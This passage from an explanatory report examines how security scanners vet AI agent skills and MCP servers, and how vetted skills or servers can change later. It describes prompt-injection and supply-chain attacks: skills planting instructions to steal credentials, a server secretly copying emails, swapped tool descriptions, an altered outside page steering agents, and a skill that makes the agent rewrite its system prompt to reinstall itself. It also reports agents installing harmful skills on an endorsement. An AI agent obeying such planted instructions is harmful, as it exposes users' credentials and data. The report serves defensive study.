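Much of the variation comes from the settings, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the alert threshold and language model used. A user who acts on any alert will catch more threats, but also get more false alarms, than one who waits for a serious finding. The language model matters too, and a weak one can make the results worse, as the small local model did. On one set of real malicious skills, Yang, Ying and colleagues found that AI-Infra-Guard's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and precision, was 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and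 0.79 with Qwen3.6. MalSkills caught 92 of its 100 malicious skills with one model and 70 with another.

The mix of attacks in the test set affects measured accuracy just as much. When MalSkillBench counted only its 703 real malicious skills, VirusTotal's sensitivity rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. About 87% of the real skills delivered malware, mostly through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99% of those, but only 9% of the real skills that stole credentials. A scanner can therefore score well on real malware by recognising the current campaign, whereas scoring well on planted samples depends on detecting varied attacks. Neither kind of test predicts how well a scanner will detect the next campaign.

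How well a planted attack is hidden also depends on the skill of the person or model that wrote it. Chen, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could disguise an attack better than their samples do. Other planted attacks may be unrealistically hard to detect because they use methods that real attackers have hardly tried.

The benign skills in a test can also distort its results. Wang and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on part of their collection. It wrongly flagged 9% of the benign skills in a random selection of the remainder. On skills from collections held out of training, it caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. It seems to have learned how particular collections were written and treated unfamiliar styles as dangerous. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports the same problem for every trained detector it tested. Wang and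 colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text, so the scanners' very low sensitivities don't show how well they can perform on a whole package.

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a one-day test at Workloft, a small company. Workloft planted ten malicious skills and ran SkillSpector without its language model. The scanner reported a serious finding for nine of them. Workloft also ran it on 107 real skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, where it produced 276 serious findings. Staff read all 276 and found no malware. Seven accurately described risky settings or habits, and 269 were false alarms, some caused by security files that quoted an attack in order to block it. Ten planted skills are too few to estimate sensitivity reliably. Among the real items, a rule that blocked anything with a serious finding would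 have stopped 41 of the 107.

### What scanners get wrong

Yang, Ying and colleagues read through the scanners' findings to see how the errors arose. Many false alarms came from flagging a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed it. Others came from treating an unintentional weakness or sparse documentation as malice, from matching keywords (a rule for prompt injection may match any use of "ignore"), or from counting a file that the scanner couldn't fully read as evidence against the skill.

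The scanners missed some attacks because their rules did not cover them. In other cases, the scanner found the harmful behaviour but rated it too mild to block, or a later review stage, added to reduce false alarms, dismissed a correct finding as harmless or out of scope.

Scanners can mistake safety measures for threats. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examines instructions that loosen human oversight, such as telling an agent to act without asking, and guardrails that tighten it. Guardrails accounted for 23% to 29% of the flags from the Cisco and SkillSpector scanners. Cisco's share fell to 13% when its scanner used a language model. The best scanner setting reached an F1 of 0.36 at finding the loosening instructions. The same kind of model reached 0.65 when the researchers asked it directly about oversight instead of malice.

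Some errors seem easy to fix. Yang, Ying and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the failures they had found, and its average F1 improved in eight of nine test settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

### Are several scanners better than one?

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) use data from 67,453 ClawHub skills to argue for combining scanners because they examine different things. Of the skills flagged by VirusTotal, SkillSpector or static analysis, 81.9% were flagged by only one of the three. Agreement between any two scanners was barely above chance. Some of the researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and the others for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, so they know the system well but also have a stake in it.

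Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry should treat each scanner as one layer of evidence and not let any of them decide alone. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how to turn three results into one decision. Their counts show how much depends on the rule:

| Rule | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Any scanner flags it | 35,600 | 52.8% |
| At least two flag it | 6,447 | 9.6% |
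| All three flag it | 468 | 0.7% |

A majority vote works badly when the scanners specialise in different threats. ClawHub's own review judged 206 of these skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector 14, and the published counts imply that at most 34 had flags from two or more scanners. A majority vote would therefore have passed at least 172 of the 206, usually because only VirusTotal had flagged them, even though they were the kind of malware it is built to find. The 206 verdicts are the registry's best guess at which skills were dangerous, but they are a weak standard of truth because they came from an automated system with access to the scanners' results.

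Flagging a skill whenever any scanner does avoids this problem but creates many more false alarms. By a rough calculation from Xiong and Zhang's rates, the language-model scanner alone would flag about 97 of the 276 skills in their pool, 65 of them correctly. Adding the other two scanners brings the total to 122 flags, but only about 70 correct ones. About 18% of the 25 extra flags are correct, which is no better than picking at random from the skills that no scanner flagged, 24% of which should have been flagged. The numbers are small, and the two extra scanners might do better at finding outright malware. Still, Xiong and Zhang rightly warn that a lack of overlap doesn't prove that scanners complement one another, since scanners also disagree when some of them are wrong. They conclude that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote can replace human judgement.

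Adding a malicious-package detector and a prompt-injection detector barely changed the F1 scores of the two most accurate scanners tested in MalSkillBench, Sentry and AI-Infra-Guard. Even with the most favourable choice of detectors, Sentry's F1 went from 88.6% to 88.5% when a skill was flagged if any of the three tools flagged it. AI-Infra-Guard's F1 rose from 85.6% to 85.9% when at least one detector had to confirm its flags. The paper attributes these results to each detector reading only a skill's code or only its text, when the best evidence is often whether the two match.

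Requiring all three tools to agree reduced wrong flags to between 1.2% and 1.6% of good skills, but sensitivity fell to about 36%. At those rates, the tools would catch about 37 of the 104 malicious skills in the illustrative registry of 65,000 and raise roughly 800 to 1,000 false alarms, so 3% to 5% of flags would be right instead of 0.5%. This would be useful for deciding which skills a human reviewer reads first, but a poor way to decide which skills are safe, because about 67 malicious ones would pass.

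## What can a clean scan not establish?

A clean verdict means that one version of a scanner, on one date, found nothing that matched its rules in one exact set of bytes. Written out in full, a clean result for the `csv-summary` skill might look like this:

```
item      csv-summary, content hash 9f2c41...
scanner   example-scanner 3.1, rules of 28 November 2026
checks    patterns: complete / language model: skipped
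date      1 December 2026
result    no findings
```

Registries usually shorten a scan result to a tick or the word "Pass", which hides its limits. The result applies only to the exact file scanned, identified by its hash, so it doesn't carry over to the next version or even to a copy with one altered character. The scan date also matters because scanners improve. A published version on ClawHub never changes, so if a daily rescan produces a different result, the scanner or its database has probably changed.

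The list of checks matters because "no findings" can also mean that the scanner couldn't examine the server or skill. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static analyser flagged both of the servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't yet parse properly. When the researchers ran those seven in a sandbox, their tool flagged them all. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that records whether its language-model checks finished, failed or never ran, so that a missing check isn't mistaken for a clean result. Its model review skipped 34 of 1,587 skills because their instructions were too long.

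Scanner makers are open about these limits. Cisco's *FAQ* says that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

### Harmless intent and dangerous access

Many scanners look mainly for malice, so a clean verdict doesn't show how much damage a well-meant skill could do. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured intent and access separately for 6,309 listings from skillsmp.com and ClawHub. About one in 20 received a threat verdict, but a quarter had serious exposure and half appeared able to run shell commands. Gandhi and colleagues found 41 distinct vulnerabilities in popular GitHub repositories and no evidence of intent to harm.

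Pandey and colleagues also tested their clean verdicts by reading 140 randomly chosen benign-rated listings in full. They found no missed threats, which puts the miss rate among such listings below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If 0.16% of listings are malicious, as Liu, Chen and colleagues found elsewhere, a random sample of 140 would contain no malicious skill about 80% of the time, even if the scanner had caught nothing.

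### Content outside the package

A skill can instruct an agent to read a web page, install a package or load further instructions from an address. None of that material is in the bundle, so the hash doesn't cover it. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) treats such skills as a particular concern, because the outside content can carry instructions and can change after someone has decided to trust the skill. A scanner that follows the links can check only what the address returned at the time of the scan. Pandey and colleagues check whether the packages, repositories and accounts that a skill names exist, but they point out that a dependency can exist without being authentic or benign.

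Gandhi and colleagues' scanner missed a flaw of this kind. Analysts read 52 skills by hand and found nine flaws, eight of which the scanner had also found. In the ninth, a skill manager fetched content from a registry during installation, and the agent treated that content as standing instructions in later sessions.

### Code on a remote server

A remote server may not run the same code that a scanner read. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) gives several innocent reasons: the operator may have deployed another version, changed the settings or wrapped the server in additional software. A scan of the registry entry or the public source would not reveal these differences.

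Testing the live server avoids that problem, but the result may not stay true for long. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, tested 414 of them and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third of four rounds, 41.6% had disappeared by the fourth, about three days later, so any third-round verdicts on them would have been obsolete. Padilla takes the disappearances as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, though short-lived demonstration servers would produce the same pattern.

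### Runs that the sandbox did not try

A sandbox provides evidence only about the runs that took place in it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) limits its findings to "the exercised scenario". According to *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), which describes a scanner for MCP servers, a sandbox may lack working credentials, network services, enough time for slow behaviour, or particular conditions in the environment. For example, a calendar tool may stop at the login step, so the scan does not cover what it would do with a real account.

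A sandbox scan can also come back clean by chance, because an agent may follow an instruction in one run and refuse it in the next. Gandhi and colleagues tried one attack 12 times on an agent using GPT-5.2-Codex, and it worked twice. At that rate, three sandbox runs would all look clean about 58% of the time.

Reading the files avoids the problem of untried runs but gives little evidence of what an agent will do with them. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) applied document checks to 145 real skills and found genuine writing faults, but the checks couldn't show which tools a live agent would use, in what order, or whether it would complete the task.

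### The host's model and permissions

Pandey and colleagues explain that installing a skill lets its author direct the privileges the agent already has. It gives the agent no new privileges. A clean verdict for one host may therefore not hold on another where the agent has different privileges.

The `allowed-tools` field grants access to tools but doesn't restrict it, so it doesn't show everything a skill can do. In at least one major host, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable metadata declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the bundle could do.

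Host settings can also make a bad skill less harmful. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a host that stops the agent from deleting files through the shell, which can prevent damage even after a hidden instruction has misled the model. A scanner that checks only the skill can't account for such settings.

### Why no scanner can be right about every program

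Even a scanner with all the code and unlimited time would misclassify some programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses, which are programs that infect other programs. For any detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector reports that it is clean. The detector is wrong about this program either way, because the program spreads if it is reported clean and infects nothing if it is reported as a virus.

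Rice (1953) had already proved a more general theorem in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. Sending a password to a stranger is one such behaviour. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "password", which a scanner can check by searching for it.

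Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* explains why no scanner can detect viruses perfectly. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P without letting it change real files, then infects something. The second program infects something only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector could tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Similar arguments work for password theft and other kinds of harm.

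These proofs establish that any scanner which always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs. They don't show that such programs are common. A scanner could still be right nearly all the time, or avoid one kind of error completely. For example, a scanner that flags everything misses no malicious programs. The error rates measured for today's scanners are far higher than the proofs require, so the proofs don't excuse a poor scanner. Cohen noted that any particular virus can be caught by some detection scheme, and that some virus can get past any particular scheme. Researchers have shown that a determined skill author can defeat deployed scanners.

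The theorem also allows proofs about restricted programs. A checker can accept only programs in a form it can analyse and reject the rest, including some safe ones. Bhardwaj's guarantee for SkillFortify is similarly limited because it covers only the behaviour that the analysis models. Under the theorem, a host can still confine a program so that it can't cause a certain kind of harm, even if nobody can predict whether it would otherwise cause that harm.

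Somebody has to define harm before a scanner can look for it in a skill. Evans points out that a program that replaces the advertisements on a web page could be malware or an ad blocker that the user wants. The proofs assume that a program's behaviour follows from its code and input, but the effect of a `SKILL.md` file depends on the model that reads it.

### Skills that are harmful only together

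Two skills can each deserve a clean verdict and still do harm together. Gandhi and colleagues call this a *composite vulnerability*. In their example, a backup skill saves login keys in a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public site when it prepares a support bundle. Each does what its author intended. But text on a malicious web page could lead an agent to use the backup skill and then the debugging skill, which would make the keys public.

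Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built a set of tests called SCR-Bench to measure such effects in mock environments. One part used 150 pairs of skills, each combining a skill that only finds things, such as files or devices, with one that can change them. A trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the exact target that the first had found. Across nine models, this happened in none of the trials with the first skill alone, 1.4% with the second alone and 33.6% with both. The rate with both skills ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, so even a test of the right pair provides little evidence about a host that uses another model.

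In another test, a review skill endorsed a harmful skill before the agent decided whether to install it. The average installation rate across five models rose from 1.1% to 83.9%. Claude Opus 4.5, which had done very well in the first test, installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials. The endorsement played much the same role as a clean scan, which suggests that agents, too, can trust a clean scan far too much.

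Gandhi and colleagues' scanner looks for these combinations without running the skills. It examines a new skill along with the ones already installed:

1. It builds a graph of the skills. It links two skills if one writes a file or setting that the other reads, if one calls the other by name, or if one's output could give the other a target or an approval. A language model can propose further links that appear only in the instructions.
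2. It labels each skill's capabilities, such as reading sensitive data or sending data out.
3. It applies seven rules to the graph. One of them looks for a path from a skill that reads sensitive data to a skill that sends data out.
4. A model checks each match against the files. For every link, it must quote evidence that the first skill produces something, that the second uses it, and that the agent could pass it on without the user choosing it. The final result must also exceed what the user authorised.

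On 1,325 sets of skills adapted from SCR-Bench, the scanner caught 665 of the 668 risky sets and wrongly flagged nine of the 657 harmless ones, for a sensitivity of 99.6% and a precision of 98.7%. A language model that read each set without the graph caught 657 of the risky sets but wrongly flagged 362 harmless ones, so the full method's main benefit was fewer false alarms.

Performance may be worse outside SCR-Bench. Two of the seven rules closely match how SCR-Bench constructs its harmful pairs, and half the test sets were risky, which is far from normal. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that SCR-Bench was the only public benchmark they could use.

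They also scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills, as if one person had installed them all. Of about 1.26 million possible pairs, the scanner identified two as vulnerable. One combined a skill that retrieves past conversations with a skill that posts to Slack. The other combined a feed monitor with a diagnostic tool that holds an access token. The scanner had flagged none of these four skills when it analyzed each one alone. In 12 trials of each attack, the first worked twice with GPT-5.2-Codex and seven times with GLM-5, and the second worked five times with GPT-5.2-Codex and six times with GLM-5. Such flaws therefore exist but seem rare among popular skills, although nobody knows how many the scanner missed.

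A registry can't realistically check every combination, since ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June made more than two billion pairs. A user with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, so it makes more sense to check that user's set at installation. Cisco says its scanner's optional cross-skill check detects data passing between skills, but Gandhi and colleagues say it compares skill descriptions for overlap. For MCP servers, the scanner in *Agent Smith in Action* looks for dangerous chains of tools within one server but doesn't yet cover chains across several.

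### What scanning is still good for

Scanning is fast enough to apply to everything. Gandhi and colleagues' rule-based checks took about 16 minutes for all 1,587 skills, and the language model's review of the instructions took another 55 minutes. Scanning is well suited to catching known and careless malware, because attackers often reuse their work, and blocking the copies automatically forces them to put new effort into each skill.

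A scan can also prioritize skills for human review. Liu, Chen and colleagues' first filter, for example, left less than 5% of the skills for closer study.

However, if a filter discards every skill it doesn't flag, the later stages can't catch the threats it misses. When Gandhi and colleagues tested two other scanners that work this way, the first filter had discarded more than 97% of the bad skills they missed, so the language model never saw them. It is safer to use the filter's results to decide which skills people read first, and to have them read a random sample of the unflagged skills as well. Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 unflagged skills without finding a threat to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged skills contain one.

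## How can a vetted skill or server change its behaviour later?

Suppose a reviewer reads every file in `csv-summary`, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The author can still publish a new release or hand the repository to somebody else. The script may use a library that other people update, and the instructions may link to a web page that its owner can rewrite. The operator of a remote server can replace the whole program without touching the user's machine. All of these are version drift, and several leave the approved files unchanged.

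Drift is a rug pull only if someone intends harm. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives five examples: swapping a tool description after an audit, redirecting a server's address, adding a backdoor to the code, compromising a dependency, and making many small changes that together make a safe tool harmful. Bug fixes and new features arrive by the same routes, so intent can't be inferred from the route alone.

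### How often skills and servers change

Most skills change little after their first weeks. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, traced 84,200 skills through 750,898 commits on GitHub between September 2025 and April 2026. They kept only skills with more than three commits, in repositories with some stars and recent activity, so their sample is more active than average. Even so, 58.5% of the skills had changed fewer than five times, and only 4% had changed more than 20 times. Changes came in bursts, with 83.1% made within a week of the previous one.

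The pattern is similar on ClawHub, where most of the software-engineering skills that *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) collected never received an update. A dozen had more than 20 versions, and one had 72. Some of the long histories were repeated releases with no real change, so a high version number is a poor guide to how much a skill has changed since someone reviewed it.

*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills and found that most revisions changed what the skill tells the agent to do, by altering a rule or a procedure. An AI agent or a bot had signed over a third of the commits that revised skills, about the same share as for other commits. Huang and colleagues had a language model label the reason for each change in the more active skills, and it attributed half of the changes to improving something that already worked. The rest were repairs, adaptations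 to other software and precautions against future trouble. All four categories describe honest maintenance, so the results can't show how often someone changed a skill to do harm.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) uses 120 rebuilt snapshots of the official MCP Registry, covering 89 days from April to July 2026. Over 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description. Three quarters of the servers never changed, while the 5% that changed most often produced 61% of the changes. New entries changed most often. In one group that Bharti could follow throughout, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

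*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared all the versions in the same registry in August. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or addresses, and 40.6% had done so "silently". A change counts as silent if the server keeps its identifiers while its description or destination changes. Rewriting a one-line summary is enough, and this had happened to 3,242 servers, so the word makes the finding sound worse than it is. About 21% of all servers in the registry had changed, close to Bharti's figure of a quarter.

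Neither study could observe the tool descriptions that a model reads. A registry entry's description is a summary of at most 100 characters, and Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools themselves and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions. The samples and periods differ, but tools seem to change far more than their listings do.

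### A new release by the same author

The best-known malicious update to an MCP server came in postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. Its developer, known as phanpak, had copied the code and name of Postmark's own project. According to Koi, the first 15 versions did only what the developer said they did. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's own address. Koi disclosed this on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, and called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

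A clean scan of version 1.0.15 could have been correct without showing whether version 1.0.16 was safe. The tool kept sending emails and reporting success, so neither the agent nor the user had an obvious reason to check it again.

Koi's account of the damage is much less certain than its account of the code. It estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day, assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that these represented 300 organisations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi admits that this is guesswork. It also says people had relied on the tool for months, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September. If that is right, all 15 clean versions appeared within about two days, and the weekly download figure describes a package that was less than two weeks old.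 The developer would then look more like an impostor who began with harmless versions than a trusted author who went bad.

After Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm without giving one. Existing copies would keep forwarding email until somebody removed them.

In August 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells agent security, described a larger campaign on skills.sh. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, attackers cloned real skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless while people installed them. Later they added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and database logins and send them to the attackers' servers.

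One family of these skills accounts for the 1.7 million downloads mentioned earlier. Zenity stressed that these were total installations, not unique victims. The total also includes people who installed a harmless version and never updated it. The people at risk were those who installed or updated a skill after it changed, and they could be a small part of the total or most of it.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure, but TechRadar reports that users still had to delete installed copies by hand. Deletion may not always have been enough, because Zenity found one skill that told the agent to rewrite its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives in each session, so that it would reinstall the skill if it was deleted. The researchers also found hundreds of empty packages, which contain nothing for a scanner to detect, and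 believe attackers had reserved the names for later use.

An update can also come from an honest author's account without the author's knowledge. On 26 November 2026, the security company AIR reported a campaign it named TrojanPony, in which counterfeit copies of popular coding skills stole developers' access credentials and then infected other software projects. The campaign had affected 487 GitHub repositories, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (自由時報, 2026). If a developer with a good name and a long record of clean releases installs one bad skill, the next one may therefore appear to come from that developer.

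### A change of owner

Projects change owners for ordinary reasons. An author loses interest and passes a skill to a keen user, or a company buys a small tool and moves it to its own account. The new owner may maintain it better, but people who trusted the skill because of its author now depend on someone they have never assessed, and the files may not show that the owner has changed.

A hostile change is easiest where a skill's or server's address depends on an account name. If a GitHub user gives up a name and a stranger later acquires it, old links can lead to the stranger's files. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) treats such takeovers as a supply-chain attack. It says that software taken straight from GitHub is exposed unless the user locks it to a specific commit, but that software from a package manager such as npm isn't directly exposed. Many skills come straight from GitHub,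 so the risk applies to them.

AIR has applied the same idea to skills under the name SkillJacking. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked by taking over the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. Both figures come from AIR, which sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons. They are best read as a measure of exposure, because control of a repository lets somebody decide what users receive next but doesn't alter the copies they already have. An agent whose owner never updates the skill could count as affected while still running the original author's code.

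When a repository changes owner, a new scan may not reveal the new risk. The new owner can leave the files alone for weeks, so their hash and scan results stay the same. To notice the transfer, reviewers have to check who controls the repository as well as what is in it.

The official MCP Registry's name checks make this kind of takeover harder, because anyone reclaiming a name needs control of the same account or domain. Bharti found 778 cases in which a server disappeared from the registry and later returned. The description had changed in 12 cases, and some part of the entry had changed in 43. Nearly all the rest were identical, which suggests brief technical faults. The data doesn't include ownership, so it's unclear whether the server had a new owner in any of the 12 cases.

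### A moving reference

A reference such as "latest" or a Git branch name points to whatever the author published most recently, so the software a user fetches can change while their settings stay the same. A repository's owner can usually move even a specific version tag, such as `v1.2`, to a different commit.

A moving reference can't cause an attack by itself, because it only delivers changes that somebody makes elsewhere. But people who install through one can receive those changes without deciding to. Someone who requested the latest version of postmark-mcp from npm on 16 September 2025 would have got a clean version. The same command a day or two later could have fetched the version that copied emails.

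A server can change even in a short gap between review and installation. Kraishan found that, among registry servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days and the median gap between changed versions was one day. Many of these changes are probably authors correcting listings they have just published. Even so, two colleagues who follow the same instructions a day apart may install different versions, only one of which matches the version reviewed.

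A reference that moves can cause the same problem for scanners. Bharti runs a service that assesses the descriptions in the official registry, and found that 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts (4.0%) applied to text that publishers had replaced. Publishers had changed 368 of these descriptions after the scan, while the other 379 verdicts were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. These counts cover one service and come from its operator, but they show why a recent scan date doesn't prove that the scanner read the current version.

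### A dependency

A server pinned to an exact version can still behave differently after it is reinstalled. In a field test reported in *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) installed public MCP servers at exact versions and recorded how their tools answered a set of harmless requests. They repeated the requests at intervals over eleven weeks. Since some tools' answers always vary slightly, the team counted a change only if it exceeded a tool's normal variation. Of 59 tools on 16 servers, seven changed their answers, although no server's version number had changed.

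Three of the seven tools changed when the team had to reinstall four servers from npm. The team chose the same server versions as before, but two file tools and a tool on a reference server returned different error messages. The wording came from a library that the servers use to check incoming requests. The toolkit used to build the servers accepts any release of that library within a range covering two major versions, so a new installation could bring in a different release. The team hadn't recorded the original release, so it couldn't tell which release had replaced which.

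New error messages are harmless, but a malicious release of the library would have arrived the same way, and a reviewer who had read every line of the server's own package would have missed it. Skills carry the same risk when their instructions include installing a package.

Kraishan's scanner found unpinned or unverified dependencies in 3.0% of the 14,353 servers whose code it could read. The real exposure is probably wider, because the scanner's pattern matches dependencies with no version limit, and the library in the field test had a very loose limit.

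### A web page that the skill tells the agent to read

AIR demonstrated this form of drift in June 2026 with a skill that referred the agent to an outside web page. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. AIR then changed the page without changing the package. It deliberately limited the new page to getting agents to send AIR their user's email address, and used the addresses to count how many agents it had reached.

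AIR puts that number at about 26,000, including some on corporate accounts, and says it could have taken full control of every one. The Hacker News (2026) points out that nobody else has confirmed these claims and that AIR was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills, which its write-up promoted. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the figure to AIR. It is doubtful that AIR could have taken full control of every agent, since an attacker's reach would have depended on each agent's permissions.

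Outside sources support other parts of the story. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill on GitHub and found its submission, its review and the file itself, which was still available three months after AIR's report. This establishes that the skill was real and that people could install it, but not how many did. The Hacker News adds that the scanners AIR named do check only the package they receive, and that others have independently demonstrated the same blind spot.

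Hoppe also points out that every instruction in the file is one an honest author might write for a new and fast-changing tool, which limits what better scanning of the package could achieve. A more careful reading could show that the skill depends on an outside page, but its safety depended on who controlled that page and what they would put there next.

Authors link to current documentation because it changes, so banning all such links would leave skills with copies that slowly go out of date. Anthropic's narrower ban, on fetching *instructions* from elsewhere, may be hard to apply because an agent may treat any setup guide as instructions.

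### A remote server's code or tool descriptions

Invariant Labs, a security company, described the rug pull for MCP servers in April 2025. *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You* (Totten, 2026) sets out that account step by step. A user connects to a server, reads its tool descriptions and approves them. Later, the server sends a different description for a tool with the same name, and the host passes it to the model as guidance. The user's approval still stands, although it was for the earlier description.

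The new description can take effect before the agent calls the tool, because the model reads it as soon as the host lists the available tools. A host that asks permission for each tool call may therefore ask too late. Invariant also showed that one server's description can influence how the agent uses another server's tools, so a rarely used tide-table server could affect what the agent does with a trusted email server.

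Invariant shows that the attack is possible but doesn't report an incident. Kraishan likewise says that the attack has been proven in the laboratory, but that such demonstrations don't establish how common rug pulls are. Hosts may also have improved since March 2026, when *MCP-38* stated that MCP clients did not alert users to a changed tool definition. But the operator of a malicious server has no reason to have it send the protocol's notice of changed tools, and a host that receives one may simply load the new text.

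A local server can change its behaviour even at a fixed version, because it may rely on someone else's remote service, which a hash of the local code doesn't cover. The servers in the *ProbeID* field test ran locally at fixed versions, but the answers of four tools still changed because of the online services behind them. Three of the tools belonged to a weather server, whose answers should change. The fourth recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and the team never found out why its answers changed. Totten, who writes for Zuplo, a company that sells a gateway for MCP traffic, draws a useful but oversimplified contrast between remote servers and local ones, whose tool definitions are said to change only when the user changes them.

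Some changes to remote servers show up in the registry. Kraishan found 370 servers that had kept their name but moved to a different host address. Most were surely routine migrations, as Kraishan says, but the registry gives its operators and users no way to tell a migration from a takeover. Replacing the program behind an unchanged address is even harder to notice, because it leaves no trace in the registry.

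Ordinary breakage is far more common than any known attack. *MCPEvol-Bench* followed remote servers for twelve weeks and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, which it attributes to failed deployments and compatibility conflicts. A user who notices that a remote server has started behaving oddly is therefore much more likely to be seeing a careless update than a rug pull, so a real rug pull is easy to dismiss.

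### The host's model and the software around it

The same files can produce different behaviour when a host moves to a new model. In the earlier tests, the paired skills often caused harm with DeepSeek-V4 but caused none with Claude Opus 4.5. Those models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show how much a routine upgrade would matter. An upgrade could also make a risky skill safer if the new model is better at refusing bad instructions.

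There seems to be no known case of an attacker using a model change this way, and few attackers could arrange one. The practical concern is that a company might test a skill thoroughly, switch models a month later and keep relying on the old test.

The instructions around a skill can change too. *Agent Skill Evolution* compared commits of similar size within the same repositories and found that those revising a skill were more likely than others to also change the host's configuration, mainly files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which hold standing instructions for agents. A reviewer who examines only the skill's folder will miss these changes.

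A skill can also become wrong without being changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) studies skills that explain how to use a particular piece of software. When the software's developers publish a new release, the skill's advice may no longer fit it, even though nobody intended harm. For example, a skill might still recommend a setting whose meaning has changed. The agent may get no error message, so the problem may go unnoticed.

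### Telling maintenance from attack

None of these long-run studies measured what share of changes were malicious. The known cases show that harmful updates happen, but they can't be used to estimate that share, because security companies publicise the attacks they find and not ordinary bug fixes.

The share of changes that are attacks is probably very low. Bharti counted about 39 changed descriptions a day in the official registry during the last month of the study. If one of those changes each week were an attack, a number chosen only for illustration, attacks would make up about one in 270 changes, and a check that flagged every change would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

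Kraishan's search for tool poisoning supports the same conclusion. It found no overt cases in the source code of 14,353 servers, which puts the true rate of overt poisoning below about 0.03%. However, the search relied on text patterns, so it would miss disguised instructions. It also couldn't cover remote servers with private code, where tool descriptions are easiest to change unnoticed.

Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity scanner finding. This is weak evidence of malice, because the most likely explanation, which Kraishan also prefers, is that careless developers both change their listings often and write less secure code. Frequent change could still be an easy way to choose which servers to examine first.

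Comparing scan results before and after an update is a limited guide to whether a skill has become safer. Huang and colleagues took 876 commits intended to improve a skill's security and ran two scanners on the versions before and after each commit. The number of serious findings from Cisco's scanner fell in 15.2% of cases and rose in 12.5%. With Snyk's scanner, it fell in 10.8% and rose in 7.3%. Some of the commits may have failed to fix anything, but scanners also tend to mistake security instructions for threats, so an extra finding after an update doesn't mean that the skill's author has turned hostile.

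A useful way to judge an update is to check whether it lets the software reach anything new, such as another recipient, another website or a password it didn't read before. An honest update may do this too, but its author should be able to explain why. Neither an update's size nor a bot's signature is a reliable sign of malice, because the malicious change to postmark-mcp added only one line and many routine commits carry a bot's signature.

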